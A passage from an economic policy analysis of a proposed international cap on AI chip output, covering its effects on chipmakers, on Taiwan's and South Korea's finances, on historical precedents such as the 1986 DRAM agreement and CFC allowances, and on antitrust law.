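ASML is a closer match, because equipment makers would lose growth without getting higher prices. In 2025 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, withdrew a forecast that sales would grow the following year, and the shares fell 11 percent, according to The Edge Singapore. He blamed trade disputes and global tensions, but three months later demand for AI chips had made him more optimistic. If doubt about one year's growth cut the share price that much, a lasting end to growth would probably cost shareholders far more.

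ASML's shares rose when it raised its sales forecast on July 15, 2026, but TSMC's shares fell the next day when it raised its capital budget. *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) attributes the fall to the higher spending and to a warning that TSMC's new 2-nanometer process would reduce margins for a while. Analysts, who had expected a budget of $53.6 billion, then raised their forecasts for TSMC's revenue and profit but lowered those for the cash left after investment.

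TSMC's investors evidently disliked some part of this news, but the fall doesn't show that they would prefer no growth. They may have wanted the same growth at a lower cost. The warning about margins also makes it impossible to tell how much of the fall the budget caused.

Memory-chip shares better support the idea that some owners would welcome restraint. At the end of July, Samsung reported a record quarterly operating profit of 89.5 trillion won ($62 billion), more than 19 times its profit a year earlier, and SK hynix also reported record results. Both companies' shares fell sharply that week. Kim (2026), in *Samsung posts record $62 billion profit*, reports that investors worried about the companies' plans to spend heavily on new capacity. In June they had announced a joint investment of 800 trillion won in a new chipmaking hub, almost nine times Samsung's profit for the quarter.

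These investors have reason to fear expansion because memory makers, like the two rivals in the earlier example, tend to produce more than is good for them as a group. A binding limit on all producers would prevent this overproduction.

But expansion was only one of the worries. A state-owned Chinese company was reportedly mass-producing lithography machines, and the Chinese memory maker ChangXin had just had a strong stock market debut. SK hynix's profit was also below analysts' forecasts, and its shares fell more than 9 percent on the day it reported. Samsung said it expected the memory shortage to get worse in 2027, so its managers at least did not think they were building too much.

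An AI chip cap might not restrain memory supply the way memory investors want, because Samsung, SK hynix and ChangXin could still finish their new plants and use them to make ordinary memory.

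## What would Taiwan, South Korea and other states gain or lose?

A price rise that falls mostly on foreign buyers can make an exporting country richer, even though the world as a whole loses. A government can sometimes improve its country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports, by limiting how much of a product is exported. This works only if foreign buyers have few other sources, and it works best if most of the product is sold abroad, because buyers at home pay the higher price too. Taiwan's advanced processors and South Korea's memory chips come close to meeting both conditions.

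### Export taxes and quotas

Suppose all the chips in the earlier example come from one country, where many firms compete, and all the buyers live abroad. The price is 100 minus the number of chips sold, and each chip costs 20 to make, so the firms sell 80 chips at 20 and make no profit. If the government puts a tax of 40 on each exported chip, the price abroad rises to 60, foreigners buy 40 chips and the government collects 1,600. The firms still receive 20 per chip, so the foreign buyers pay the whole tax.

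An export quota of 40 chips leads to the same price and the same 1,600, but the money goes to whoever holds the quota. The government collects it if it auctions the quotas, and the firms keep it if they get the quotas for free. If the buyers' governments issue free import permits instead, the importers may get the money.

The buyers lose 2,400, which is more than the exporting country gains. They pay 1,600 extra for the chips they still buy and lose another 800 in value from the chips they no longer buy. Their governments therefore have a reason to retaliate or to subsidize other suppliers.

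The gain also depends on how much the exporters already charge. A single firm that made all the chips would already charge 60, so a quota of 40 would add nothing. The argument therefore applies better to memory, where three companies compete, than to Nvidia's design business. TSMC has little competition but charges less than its customers would pay, so Taiwan could in principle collect the difference with an export tax. However, American companies would bear most of that tax, and Taiwan relies on the United States for protection. A global cap would raise prices without Taiwan having to act alone.

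### South Korea gains from prices, Taiwan from output

South Korea has already had a large terms-of-trade gain without a cap. Its real GDP grew 3.4 percent from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, and a central bank official attributed about half of that growth to semiconductors, according to 凤凰网's *韩国GDP创季度新高* (2026). Real gross domestic income, which measures what the country's production can buy, rose 18.8 percent. Xinhua's *S. Korea's real GDP grows 1.0 pct on quarter in Q3* (2026) attributes this rise, the fastest in nearly 49 years, to soaring chip prices.

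Taiwan's boom seems to depend less on high prices than South Korea's. Taiwan's statistics agency expects the economy to grow 13.28 percent in 2026, the most since 1978, as EconoTimes reported in *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). That figure excludes price changes, so it mostly reflects more and better products. A freeze on output would let South Korea keep part of what it has gained from high prices, but it would end the main source of Taiwan's growth.

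The table compares the two economies. Taiwan's trade and tax figures come from EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026) and CNA's *財部：今年營所稅估逾1.2兆元 可望再創新高* (2026). South Korea's figures come from 이 (2026), in *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체' [종합]*; 박 (2026), in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*; and Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026).

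| | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth, 2026 | 13.28% | 3.9% |
| Expected growth, 2027 | 6.51% | 4.1% |
| Share of exports | Two technology categories: 83% (October 2026) | Chips: 52% (November 2026), up from 28% a year earlier |
| Corporate tax, 2025 | Over NT$1 trillion | About 85 trillion won |
| Corporate tax, 2026 | Over NT$1.2 trillion budgeted (about $38 billion) | 136 trillion won forecast (about $101 billion) |

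Taiwan's 83 percent figure includes products other than chips, and many of the products contain imported parts. Taiwan's imports rose 75 percent in the year to October, while its exports rose 59 percent. Some of the import spending presumably went to expensive Korean memory.

Taiwan and South Korea now depend heavily on the chip industry. The sector that includes chips, computers and optical equipment made up 20.7 percent of South Korea's economy in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 7.5 percent between 2022 and 2025.

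### Taxing and sharing the windfall

Samsung and SK hynix may earn a combined operating profit of 638 trillion won in 2026, up from 91 trillion in 2025. The South Korean government expects to collect 216.7 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027 (Park, 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*), about 132 trillion more than in 2025. If the two companies accounted for the whole increase, the state would collect about 24 won of every extra 100 won they earned.

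This is a rough estimate because tax lags behind profit. In the first half of 2026 the two companies earned 245 trillion won but paid only 11.2 trillion in corporate tax, mostly on their 2025 results, as 권 reported in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 상반기 법인세 11.2조…역대 두번째* (2026). Tax credits for research and new plants also reduce what they owe, but the state collects tax on the bonuses and dividends they pay.

TSMC's results for the second quarter of 2026 imply an income tax charge of about NT$155 billion, or 18 percent of its profit before tax. Four such charges would equal roughly half of the corporate tax Taiwan budgeted for the year, although TSMC owes some of its tax to other governments. Taiwan's treasury has also gained from taxes on share trading, which rose sharply with the stock market (Hsu, 2026, *Tax revenue surges amid boom in stock market*).

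Politicians in both countries are already arguing over the money. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, proposed giving every resident NT$10,000, at a cost of NT$235.7 billion (Focus Taiwan, *Universal NT$10,000 cash handout to be included in 2027 budget*, 2026). The main opposition party, the Kuomintang, then proposed NT$20,000 (Focus Taiwan, *KMT proposes NT$20,000 universal cash handout*, 2026). In October the legislature sent the opposition's bill directly to a second reading (Taipei Times, *KMT sends NT$20,000 cash handout bill to second reading*, 2026).

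South Korea plans to save and invest much of its windfall. On December 2 its parliament passed a budget that should let a new Future Fund start with 201.5 trillion won ($152 billion), according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). The fund is meant to support long-term spending when tax revenue falls. Lee Tae-suk of the Korea Development Institute, a state think tank, warned that it could give policymakers too much discretion over the money.

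Some South Korean officials want companies to share their profits more directly. President Lee Jae Myung has called for a debate on using excess corporate gains to narrow the pay gap between large and small firms, according to *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026). Nam (2026) reported in *Chipmakers face pressure to share ‘excess profits’ despite investment pledge* that the pressure continued after the Samsung and SK groups pledged to invest 4,755 trillion won in chips and AI.

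Most South Korean households have yet to benefit from the chip export boom. *Real household income falls despite chip export boom* (Park, 2026) reports that average household income fell 2.1 percent after inflation in the third quarter, and that the poorest fifth of households lost income even before inflation. South Korea's central bank expects large dividends and bonuses to raise incomes around the turn of the year. But if a cap raised chipmakers' profits while reducing construction and hiring, even less of the gain would reach ordinary workers.

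### Profit that leaves the country

Domestic income counts profits earned in a country even when they belong to foreign shareholders. Foreign investors have held roughly 70 percent of TSMC's shares in recent years, and about half of Samsung's and SK hynix's. If TSMC earned an extra NT$100 and paid NT$18 in tax, about NT$57 would belong to foreign shareholders. Taiwan would keep about NT$43, made up of the tax and NT$25 for Taiwanese shareholders. If Samsung or SK hynix earned an extra 100 won, taxed at 24 percent, South Korea would keep about 62 won.

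TSMC is paying a dividend of NT$24 per share in 2026, or about NT$620 billion in total. Foreigners own 70 percent of the company, so about NT$435 billion of that goes abroad before withholding tax, nearly twice the cost of Lai's proposed handout. Industry sources told Yonhap that Samsung will return at least 100 trillion won to shareholders, according to IANS's *Samsung, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). About half of that would leave South Korea.

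Under a cap, TSMC could spend less on new plants and pay more to shareholders, so a larger part of its profit would leave Taiwan.

### Would scarcity make Taiwan safer?

In a 2001 book, the journalist Craig Addison called Taiwan's electronics industry a "silicon shield". He argued that the United States would defend factories it depended on, and that China would hesitate to attack them because it needed them too. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021.

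Others think the factories could attract an attack. In 2021 the security scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that China could not hope to capture them. In 2022 the Chinese economist Chen Wenling said that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

A cap would strengthen both arguments. Each chip would be worth more, and other countries could not build plants to replace Taiwan's output unless they had a quota. A cap below current output would also leave some of Taiwan's capacity idle, and a government that captured the plants could quickly make far more chips than the agreement allowed. But it would first have to keep them running without Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and perhaps TSMC's engineers, which makes capturing them much less attractive than one would expect from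 the price of the chips.

American officials have another reason for concern, because a blockade or an earthquake could cut off their chip supply without an invasion. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica*, from a Spanish think tank, describes the concentration of advanced production in Taiwan as a vulnerability. It examines an American-led chip alliance, founded in December 2025, in which South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are members but Taiwan is only a guest. A cap would make chips scarcer and a supply closer to the United States more valuable, and that supply would have to come out of Taiwan's share.

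#### The Arizona plants

The latest $100 billion of TSMC's $265 billion commitment to Arizona would pay for packaging plants and several plants that make its most advanced processors. Without a cap, TSMC can expand in Arizona and Taiwan at the same time. If a cap froze its AI output at 100 wafers, making 30 of them in Arizona would leave 70 for Taiwan.

TSMC would probably prefer to use its quota in Taiwan. It expects its newer overseas plants to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. On its expected 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, that would be $3.5 billion to $7 billion a year. The plants would be even more expensive to run if a cap left them partly idle.

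The US government could refuse to sign unless Arizona received a fixed share of the quota. TSMC could fill its Arizona plants with phone processors and other uncapped products, which would protect American jobs but leave the supply of AI chips dependent on Taiwan. TSMC's schedule for Arizona depends on the market, so it could also respond to a cap by building more slowly there.

### The United States as seller and buyer

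The leading chip designers and the largest buyers are both in the United States, so a large share of the scarcity rent would move from one American company to another. If a cap limited finished chips, Nvidia would earn more at the expense of buyers such as Microsoft, and the country as a whole would gain only from sales abroad. If the cap limited wafers or memory, the extra money American buyers paid would go to Taiwan or South Korea. At the earlier illustrative price increase of $20,000 per accelerator, a million accelerators for American data centers would cost $20 billion more.

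The same is true of tax revenue. Nvidia's operating profit of $77.5 billion in the October quarter would bring in about $16 billion in tax at the federal rate of 21 percent, before deductions. But American cloud companies deduct the cost of their chips from their own taxable profits over several years, so higher chip prices would raise Nvidia's tax bill and eventually lower its customers' bills.

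Sales to China are different because the buyers are foreign. In August 2025 President Trump let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips there in exchange for a share of the revenue, as Gordon reported in *Nvidia and AMD's 'special treatment' from Trump* (2025). The later charge on H200 sales is 25 percent. If Chinese companies bought 300,000 H200s at $30,000 each, the US government would collect $2.25 billion, about 3 percent of Nvidia's operating profit for one quarter. The charge would raise more if a cap pushed up the price. But the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so any such arrangement needs another legal form.

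The arrangement may also make a cap harder to negotiate. Mario Morales, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Gordon that the arrangement showed national security was not the real purpose of American export controls. Other governments might similarly suspect that the United States wanted a cap for the money, especially if Nvidia gained from it.

### Equipment exporters, China and countries that only import

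The Netherlands and Japan would lose equipment sales without earning more on each machine. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Gordon, says both resisted aligning fully with American export controls under President Biden. Japan would lose less than one would expect from its machine makers alone, because it also leads in the materials that chip plants use up in production.

Compensating the Dutch would cost little compared with what South Korea is collecting. Under the milder of the earlier estimates, ASML would lose about €8 billion a year in operating profit, which South Korea's new fund could cover for more than a decade. But no proposal for a cap includes such payments, and the Dutch government could block a treaty's enforcement by refusing to restrict ASML's sales.

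China buys few American accelerators and has its own chip industry, so it could profit by staying outside the cap. South Korea's central bank has already seen high prices draw Chinese manufacturers into the memory market, as 홍 reported in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러* (2026). Elcano expects countries outside the American alliance to end up buying Chinese hardware. A cap that made American chips scarcer would speed up that shift.

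Countries that only import chips would pay more and collect nothing. Elcano describes them as "clients", who can buy on terms set by the United States but would be supplied after its allies if there were a disruption. But if purchase permits were tradable, a country that received free permits for 10,000 accelerators could use them or sell them for perhaps $200 million, at the earlier example's price of $20,000 each.

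### Which governments would have a fiscal reason to sign?

South Korea has the strongest fiscal reason to support a cap, but only if its government thinks the memory boom will end. Its corporate tax revenue fell by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024, when the chip market slumped. The central bank projects that memory prices in 2028 would be about half its baseline forecast if AI investment weakened, financing tightened and Chinese supply grew. A limit on all memory production could prevent such a fall, but a cap on AI chips alone might contribute to it by leaving more capacity for ordinary memory.

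If Taiwan's government gave TSMC its quota for free, the country would keep about 43 percent of the extra profit and lose most of its growth. If the government auctioned the quota, it could keep nearly all of the extra profit. The United States could also auction quotas for finished chips, collecting money from both foreign and American buyers.

These governments could not all raise money from quotas at once. Taiwan's wafer quotas would be worth little if the number of finished chips were the limit, and the American quotas would be worth little if wafers were the limit. Each government would have a fiscal reason to sign only if the treaty limited something made or designed in its own country, or if the others agreed to share what they collected.

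## What became of the profits in earlier output limits backed by governments?

Governments have limited the production or export of oil, cars, memory chips and ozone-depleting chemicals. Most of these limits raised prices for a time, but producers kept only part of the extra money. Governments and rival suppliers took some of it, and producers spent some trying to get more.

### How producers use up scarcity rent

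Suppose a government will give one company a license worth $100 million, and each applicant's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on lobbying. With two applicants, each does best by spending $25 million, so together they spend half of what the license is worth. With ten applicants, each spends $9 million, and $90 million is gone. In general:

total spending = value of the license × (applicants − 1) ÷ applicants

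The economist Gordon Tullock published this model in 1980. In a 1967 article, he had argued that economists underestimated the cost of monopolies and tariffs because they treated the extra money customers pay as only a transfer. He compared this transfer to theft, which moves goods from one person to another but also leads thieves to spend time stealing and owners to spend money on locks.

Anne Krueger named this behavior rent seeking in 1974. She estimated that the scarcity rents from government controls in India were worth about 7 percent of national income, and that import licenses alone were worth about 15 percent of Turkey's. Where officials handed out licenses in proportion to factory capacity, companies built factories they didn't need. In 1975 Richard Posner argued that companies competing freely for a monopoly would spend as much to get it as it was worth.

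Economists call it rent dissipation when producers spend their scarcity rent on lobbying and idle factories, which use up labor and materials that could have made something else. A tax instead transfers the rent to the government.

### Oil: Texas wells and OPEC quotas

In October 1930 drillers struck oil in East Texas. The enormous field lay under many owners' land, and whoever pumped fastest got the most oil. By the summer of 1931 the price of a barrel had fallen from about $1 to around 10 cents.

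The Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency, set production quotas, but producers fought them in court and smuggled out oil produced above them, known as "hot oil". The governor sent in the National Guard, and in 1935 Congress banned the shipment of hot oil to other states. By then the price of oil was back to about $1 a barrel, and the quotas helped keep prices steady for decades.

Producers wasted much of the gain on drilling. New wells brought new allowances, and the commission exempted the least productive wells from cuts, so owners drilled far more wells than they needed. By 1962 the commission let most regulated wells produce only about eight days' worth of oil a month. The economist Morris Adelman estimated that such rules wasted about $2 billion a year in the early 1960s, roughly a quarter of the value of all American crude oil.

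High prices also attracted cheaper foreign oil, so the US government limited imports from 1959 to 1973. A federal task force estimated that the limits cost consumers about $5 billion in 1969.

OPEC's founders studied the Texas system, but OPEC has no equivalent of the National Guard to enforce its limits. The oil price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, when Arab members cut output, but OPEC did not introduce formal quotas until 1982. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that its main members together pumped more than their combined quota 96 percent of the time between 1982 and 2009. He concluded that OPEC does little to restrain most members' output.

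The economist James Smith was less skeptical, finding in a 2005 study of production data that OPEC's members coordinated more than ordinary rivals would, though much less than a perfect cartel. Both findings fit a group in which Saudi Arabia does most of the cutting. Saudi output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to about 3.5 million in 1985, while other members cheated and producers in new fields in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico took customers. Saudi oil revenue fell from roughly $119 billion to $26 billion. Saudi Arabia then gave up and raised output, and in 1986 the price of oil fell by more than half.

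OPEC members also had a reason to exaggerate their reserves, because higher figures could help them argue for larger quotas. In the mid-1980s Kuwait raised its reported reserves by more than a third and the United Arab Emirates nearly tripled its own, though some of the increase may have been real.

Another loss came from leaving cheap-to-extract oil in the ground while companies elsewhere pumped costlier oil. John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker (2019) estimated that the world spent $744 billion more than necessary to produce oil between 1970 and 2014. They attributed 14 to 22 percent of this, or about $105 billion to $163 billion, to market power.

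### Cars: Japan's export limit of 1981

In 1981 American carmakers were losing money, and Congress was considering import quotas. To avoid quotas, Japan agreed to export no more than 1.68 million cars a year to the United States. The limit rose to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985, and lasted until 1994. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, divided the total among the carmakers, largely according to their past sales. Cheating was difficult because fewer than ten companies exported cars, and officials could count the cars at the ports.

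The United States charged nothing for the right to sell under the limit, so Japanese companies could keep the higher price. In *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (1999), Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes estimated how much money this involved by modeling how buyers chose between cars and calculating what prices would have been without the limit. The limit had little effect during the recession of the early 1980s but raised prices substantially later in the decade.

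Over the whole period to 1990, the limit cost American buyers about $13 billion and raised American carmakers' profits by about $10 billion. A tariff with the same effect would have raised about $11 billion for the US government. That $11 billion roughly measures the scarcity rent that Japanese carmakers kept, though they also lost sales.

Japanese companies used their quotas for more expensive cars. Suppose the limit adds $1,000 to the price of every car, so that a $5,000 car costs $6,000 and a $10,000 car costs $11,000. The better car now costs 83 percent more than the basic one instead of twice as much, so more buyers choose it. The economist Robert Feenstra found that about two thirds of the rise in Japanese car prices just after the limit began came from better cars with more equipment. Better cars cost more to make, so this kind of price increase is not all profit.

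The limit applied only to cars made in Japan. Honda began making cars in Ohio in 1982, and Nissan and Toyota also opened American plants. By 1990 such plants were making more than a million cars a year. Hyundai, a South Korean company, entered the American market in 1986 and sold nearly 170,000 cars in its first year, mostly to buyers who wanted a cheap car.

### Memory chips: the 1986 agreement

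In the mid-1980s, Japanese companies dominated the market for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, and American makers accused them of selling below cost. According to Tech Monitor, American memory makers lost $2 billion in 1985–86, and their Japanese competitors reportedly lost $4 billion.

In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin (1996) describes how the US and Japanese governments tried in July 1986 to stop Japanese companies from selling chips below cost. The US Commerce Department would calculate each Japanese company's production costs every quarter and set a minimum price for its chips. Japan would prevent sales to the United States below that price and monitor its companies' prices elsewhere. A secret letter also recorded that the American industry expected to win slightly more than 20 percent of Japan's chip market within five years.

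The agreement set no limit on output, but the only way MITI knew to raise export prices was to get companies to sell less. It issued forecasts that served as production targets, and in February 1987 it asked for a 10 percent cut. American chipmakers complained that MITI was creating artificial shortages. Clyde Prestowitz, a former American trade official, later wrote that the chipmakers' own demands amounted to "a government-led cartel".

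MITI couldn't legally force companies to cut output, though it could delay their export licenses. Many companies evaded its guidance at first, and the Japanese subsidiary of the American company Texas Instruments was reportedly among the least cooperative. Chips remained cheaper in Asia, so traders were said to fly them to Canada or Mexico and smuggle them into the United States by car. A trunk held about 25,000 chips, enough to save a buyer more than $40,000.

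The United States then enforced the agreement itself. In April 1987 President Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Japanese chipmakers began to follow MITI's guidance more closely, and by November the US government was satisfied that they had stopped selling too cheaply in other countries.

#### Who gained from dearer memory

DRAM prices normally fell quickly after a new chip came out, but the price of a common type, the 256K, rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to a boom in computer sales, but also to the production cuts, which had discouraged investment in new capacity.

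The same price floors covered EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, but EPROM prices didn't jump. Several American companies still made them, and Japan's market share was much lower. The floors therefore seem to have affected prices most where a few Japanese companies controlled supply.

Analysts estimated that Japanese companies earned $1.2 billion in 1988 from one newer type of DRAM alone. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, points out that the price floor guaranteed unusually high profits to memory producers, about 90 percent of which were Japanese. Only two independent American companies, Texas Instruments and Micron, still made DRAM. DRAM brought in up to 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold in two years.

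Irwin cites a rough estimate by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that chip buyers lost $1.2 billion, of which foreign producers gained $835 million and American producers $260 million. Foreign producers gained more than three times as much as American ones, although the policy was meant to help American chipmakers.

From 1989 MITI intervened less, but DRAM still sold for well above the price floors. According to *Flawed Policy* in Issues in Science and Technology, Brookings Institution economist Kenneth Flamm argued that the agreement had unintentionally encouraged a Japanese cartel, first under MITI's guidance and then as a private arrangement. Irwin also sees signs of unspoken cooperation, but thinks Japanese companies were more likely favoring their oldest customers than trying to punish American ones.

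#### How the gains ended

American computer makers bore much of the cost. Flamm estimated that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*. Baldwin notes that the price floor didn't apply in Japan, which gave Japanese computer makers an advantage over foreign rivals.

In 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a lobbying group to oppose the agreement. Until then, American trade officials had heard mainly from chipmakers. The officials then told chipmakers and computer makers to settle their differences themselves, and in 1991 the governments dropped the price floors but kept the 20 percent market target.

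South Korean companies were outside the agreement and could expand while Japanese firms held back. Irwin writes that high prices sped up the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, an online encyclopedia article, reports that South Korea's share of the DRAM market rose from 5 percent in 1987 to 40 percent in 2001, while Japan's fell from 75 to 20 percent. The agreement can explain only part of such a large change over 14 years.

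SK hynix grew out of the Hyundai and Goldstar memory businesses. All three companies that now make high-bandwidth memory, none of them Japanese, therefore benefited from the 1986 agreement.

### CFCs: free allowances, then a tax

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to hold CFC production at its 1986 level from mid-1989 and halve it within ten years. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000.

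The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) producers free, tradable production allowances based on their 1986 output. DuPont, the world's largest producer, received 46 percent of the American allotment and Allied-Signal 24 percent, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988). The base year had ended before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so companies could not increase their shares by producing more. They also had little to lobby for unless the EPA changed the rule.

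The commission's economists wanted the EPA to auction the allowances instead. They warned that a company with free allowances might leave some unused to keep prices high. It would also have less reason to develop a substitute, because a good one would make its allowances less valuable. Hembra (1989) told the Senate in *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* that the EPA shared the worry about substitutes but doubted it had the legal power to hold auctions.

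In August 1988 the EPA forecast that the ozone treaty's cuts could bring CFC makers $7.2 billion in extra profit. A DuPont manager replied that the company expected no windfall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*.

#### The tax on the windfall

Congress responded the next year with a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. The tax took effect in January 1990 at $1.37 a pound for the main CFCs, about twice their price at the time, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance.

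A small tax on a capped product comes out of the scarcity rent, as a charge for permits does. Suppose a chemical costs 60 cents a pound to make, and a cap raises its price to $1. Any tax up to 40 cents leaves the price at $1. With a tax of $1.37, producers must charge at least $1.97 to cover their costs. Buyers then want less than the cap allows, so the allowances lose their scarcity value.

Something like this seems to have happened. Hoerner found that the tax helped to cut production well beyond what the treaty required. Boroshok reports in *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993* that Congress had raised the rate to $3.35 by 1993, and that receipts grew from $580 million in 1992 to $757 million in 1993. The main rate doubled that year but receipts grew by only 31 percent, which suggests the taxed quantity fell by about a third. The tax also made cheating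 more profitable, and by the mid-1990s smugglers were bringing untaxed CFCs into the country.

#### Why DuPont changed sides

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, DuPont argued that new regulation of CFCs should wait for more research. It endorsed international limits in 1986, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. DuPont later said it made the promise because of its evaluation of new scientific evidence.

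*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that profit also motivated DuPont to support limits on CFCs. Americans had stopped using CFCs in most spray cans in the 1970s, which left DuPont with too much capacity and thin margins. Substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and fewer companies could make them, but customers had no reason to switch while CFCs were available. DuPont therefore hoped to profit by replacing CFCs, rather than by selling less of them at a higher price.

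The plan only partly worked. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how European spray can makers chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than DuPont's type of substitute. Electronics companies had called their cleaning solvent, CFC-113, essential, but many redesigned their production to do without it. World consumption of CFC-113 fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992.

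Chemical companies did better in refrigeration, where they had close ties to manufacturers and kept most of the market for substitutes. But German makers of household refrigerators largely switched to hydrocarbons after a Greenpeace campaign.

### Which case is closest to AI chips?

The table compares these limits with the proposed caps on AI chips.

| Limit | Producers covered | Could outsiders enter? | How long the product lasts | Technical change | Enforcement |
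|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips (proposed) | A few at each stage | Only with a quota, or from a country outside the cap | Seven to nine years | Fast | Inspections and penalties |
| Memory chips, 1986 | Six main Japanese exporters | Yes, from South Korea | Several years | Fast | Weak until the US tariffs |
| CFCs | Five in the United States | Not with CFCs, but with other technologies | Years in refrigerators, one use in sprays | Slow, then fast | Strong, with some smuggling |
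| Japanese cars | Fewer than ten | Yes, from other countries or new American plants | Ten years or more | Moderate | Strong |
| Texas oil | Thousands | Yes, through imports until 1959 | One use | Slow | Strong after 1935 |
| OPEC | About a dozen states | Yes, from other countries | One use | Slow | Weak |

The memory agreement is the closest match to an AI chip cap. A few companies made a product that was hard to copy and improved every few years, and demand was growing fast. When they limited output, the price rose within two years. But other companies outside the United States and Japan were free to expand, whereas a newcomer would need permission under a global cap.

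If China refused to join, its chipmakers would be in much the same position as Samsung in 1987. But they would have a harder task, because export controls keep the most advanced machines out of China, whereas South Korean companies could buy foreign equipment and had licensed some foreign designs.

Under the price floor in 1988, a Japanese company that ignored MITI's guidance could still sell more chips as demand grew. Under a cap, no one could legally sell more, so growing demand would push up the price instead. The gain per chip could therefore be larger and last longer than in the 1980s, and customers might find it harder to end. The computer makers only had to change a trade deal that existed to help another American industry, whereas cloud companies would have to persuade several governments to loosen a safety agreement.

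The CFC allowances are a better guide to how governments might treat the profits. Like the chip quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, they were legally binding limits on individual companies under an international agreement. Congress began taxing the expected windfall 17 months after the EPA forecast that it would be $7.2 billion. Nvidia's operating profit was $77.5 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so politicians would find it hard to overlook a windfall from a chip cap.

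DuPont welcomed the limits on CFCs because it could sell a substitute that the treaty allowed. Nvidia would have no such substitute, so the CFC case is a poor guide to whether chip producers would welcome a cap. Nvidia could at most sell better chips, as Japanese carmakers sold better cars when their exports were limited, and only if the cap covered the number of chips rather than their total performance.

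The oil cases are the least like AI chips, but the Texas wells show that the way a quota is divided can encourage overbuilding. Chipmakers would have the same incentive as the Texas landowners if they expected governments to base future quotas on capacity, and an advanced chip plant costs tens of billions of dollars.

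## Would coordinated output limits break antitrust law?

Three memory makers that agreed among themselves to produce less would commit a crime in the United States, but they would probably be safe from antitrust liability if a law ordered each of them to make the same cut. A chip cap could leave companies somewhere between these two cases, because a treaty might provide for a total without settling how much each company makes, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does.

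### Why an agreement to produce less is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Judges usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. But they treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide a market as illegal per se, without this weighing, because such agreements almost always hurt buyers. A prosecutor has to prove only that the companies agreed, and fair prices are no defense.

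Wanting to make AI safer would not excuse a private agreement either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and said price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

Informal support from officials gives companies little protection from antitrust law. In the 1930s, after the East Texas oil glut, large oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to keep it from pushing down prices. They argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged the plan. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress had created a formal procedure for approving such plans and the companies had not used it.

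A company that breaks antitrust law can be fined up to $100 million, or twice what the conspirators gained or their victims lost if that is more. Individuals face up to ten years in prison, and buyers can sue for three times the amount they were overcharged. American courts also punish agreements made abroad if they have a direct and substantial effect on American commerce. The Taiwanese display maker AU Optronics was fined $500 million in 2012 for fixing prices with its competitors at meetings in Taipei hotels.

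The other places that matter most for AI chips have similar bans.

| | Main rule | Highest fine for a company | Room for limits backed by a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Sherman Act, section 1 | $100 million, or twice the gain or loss | An exemption from Congress, or one of the defenses below |
| European Union | Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which names limits on production | 10% of worldwide sales | Limits that leave companies no choice |
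| South Korea | Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act, article 40 | 20% of affected sales, under a 2021 revision | Acts that another law authorizes, which courts interpret narrowly |
| Taiwan | Fair Trade Act, article 15 | 10% of the previous year's sales, in serious cases | Advance approval from the Fair Trade Commission for reasons listed in the law |

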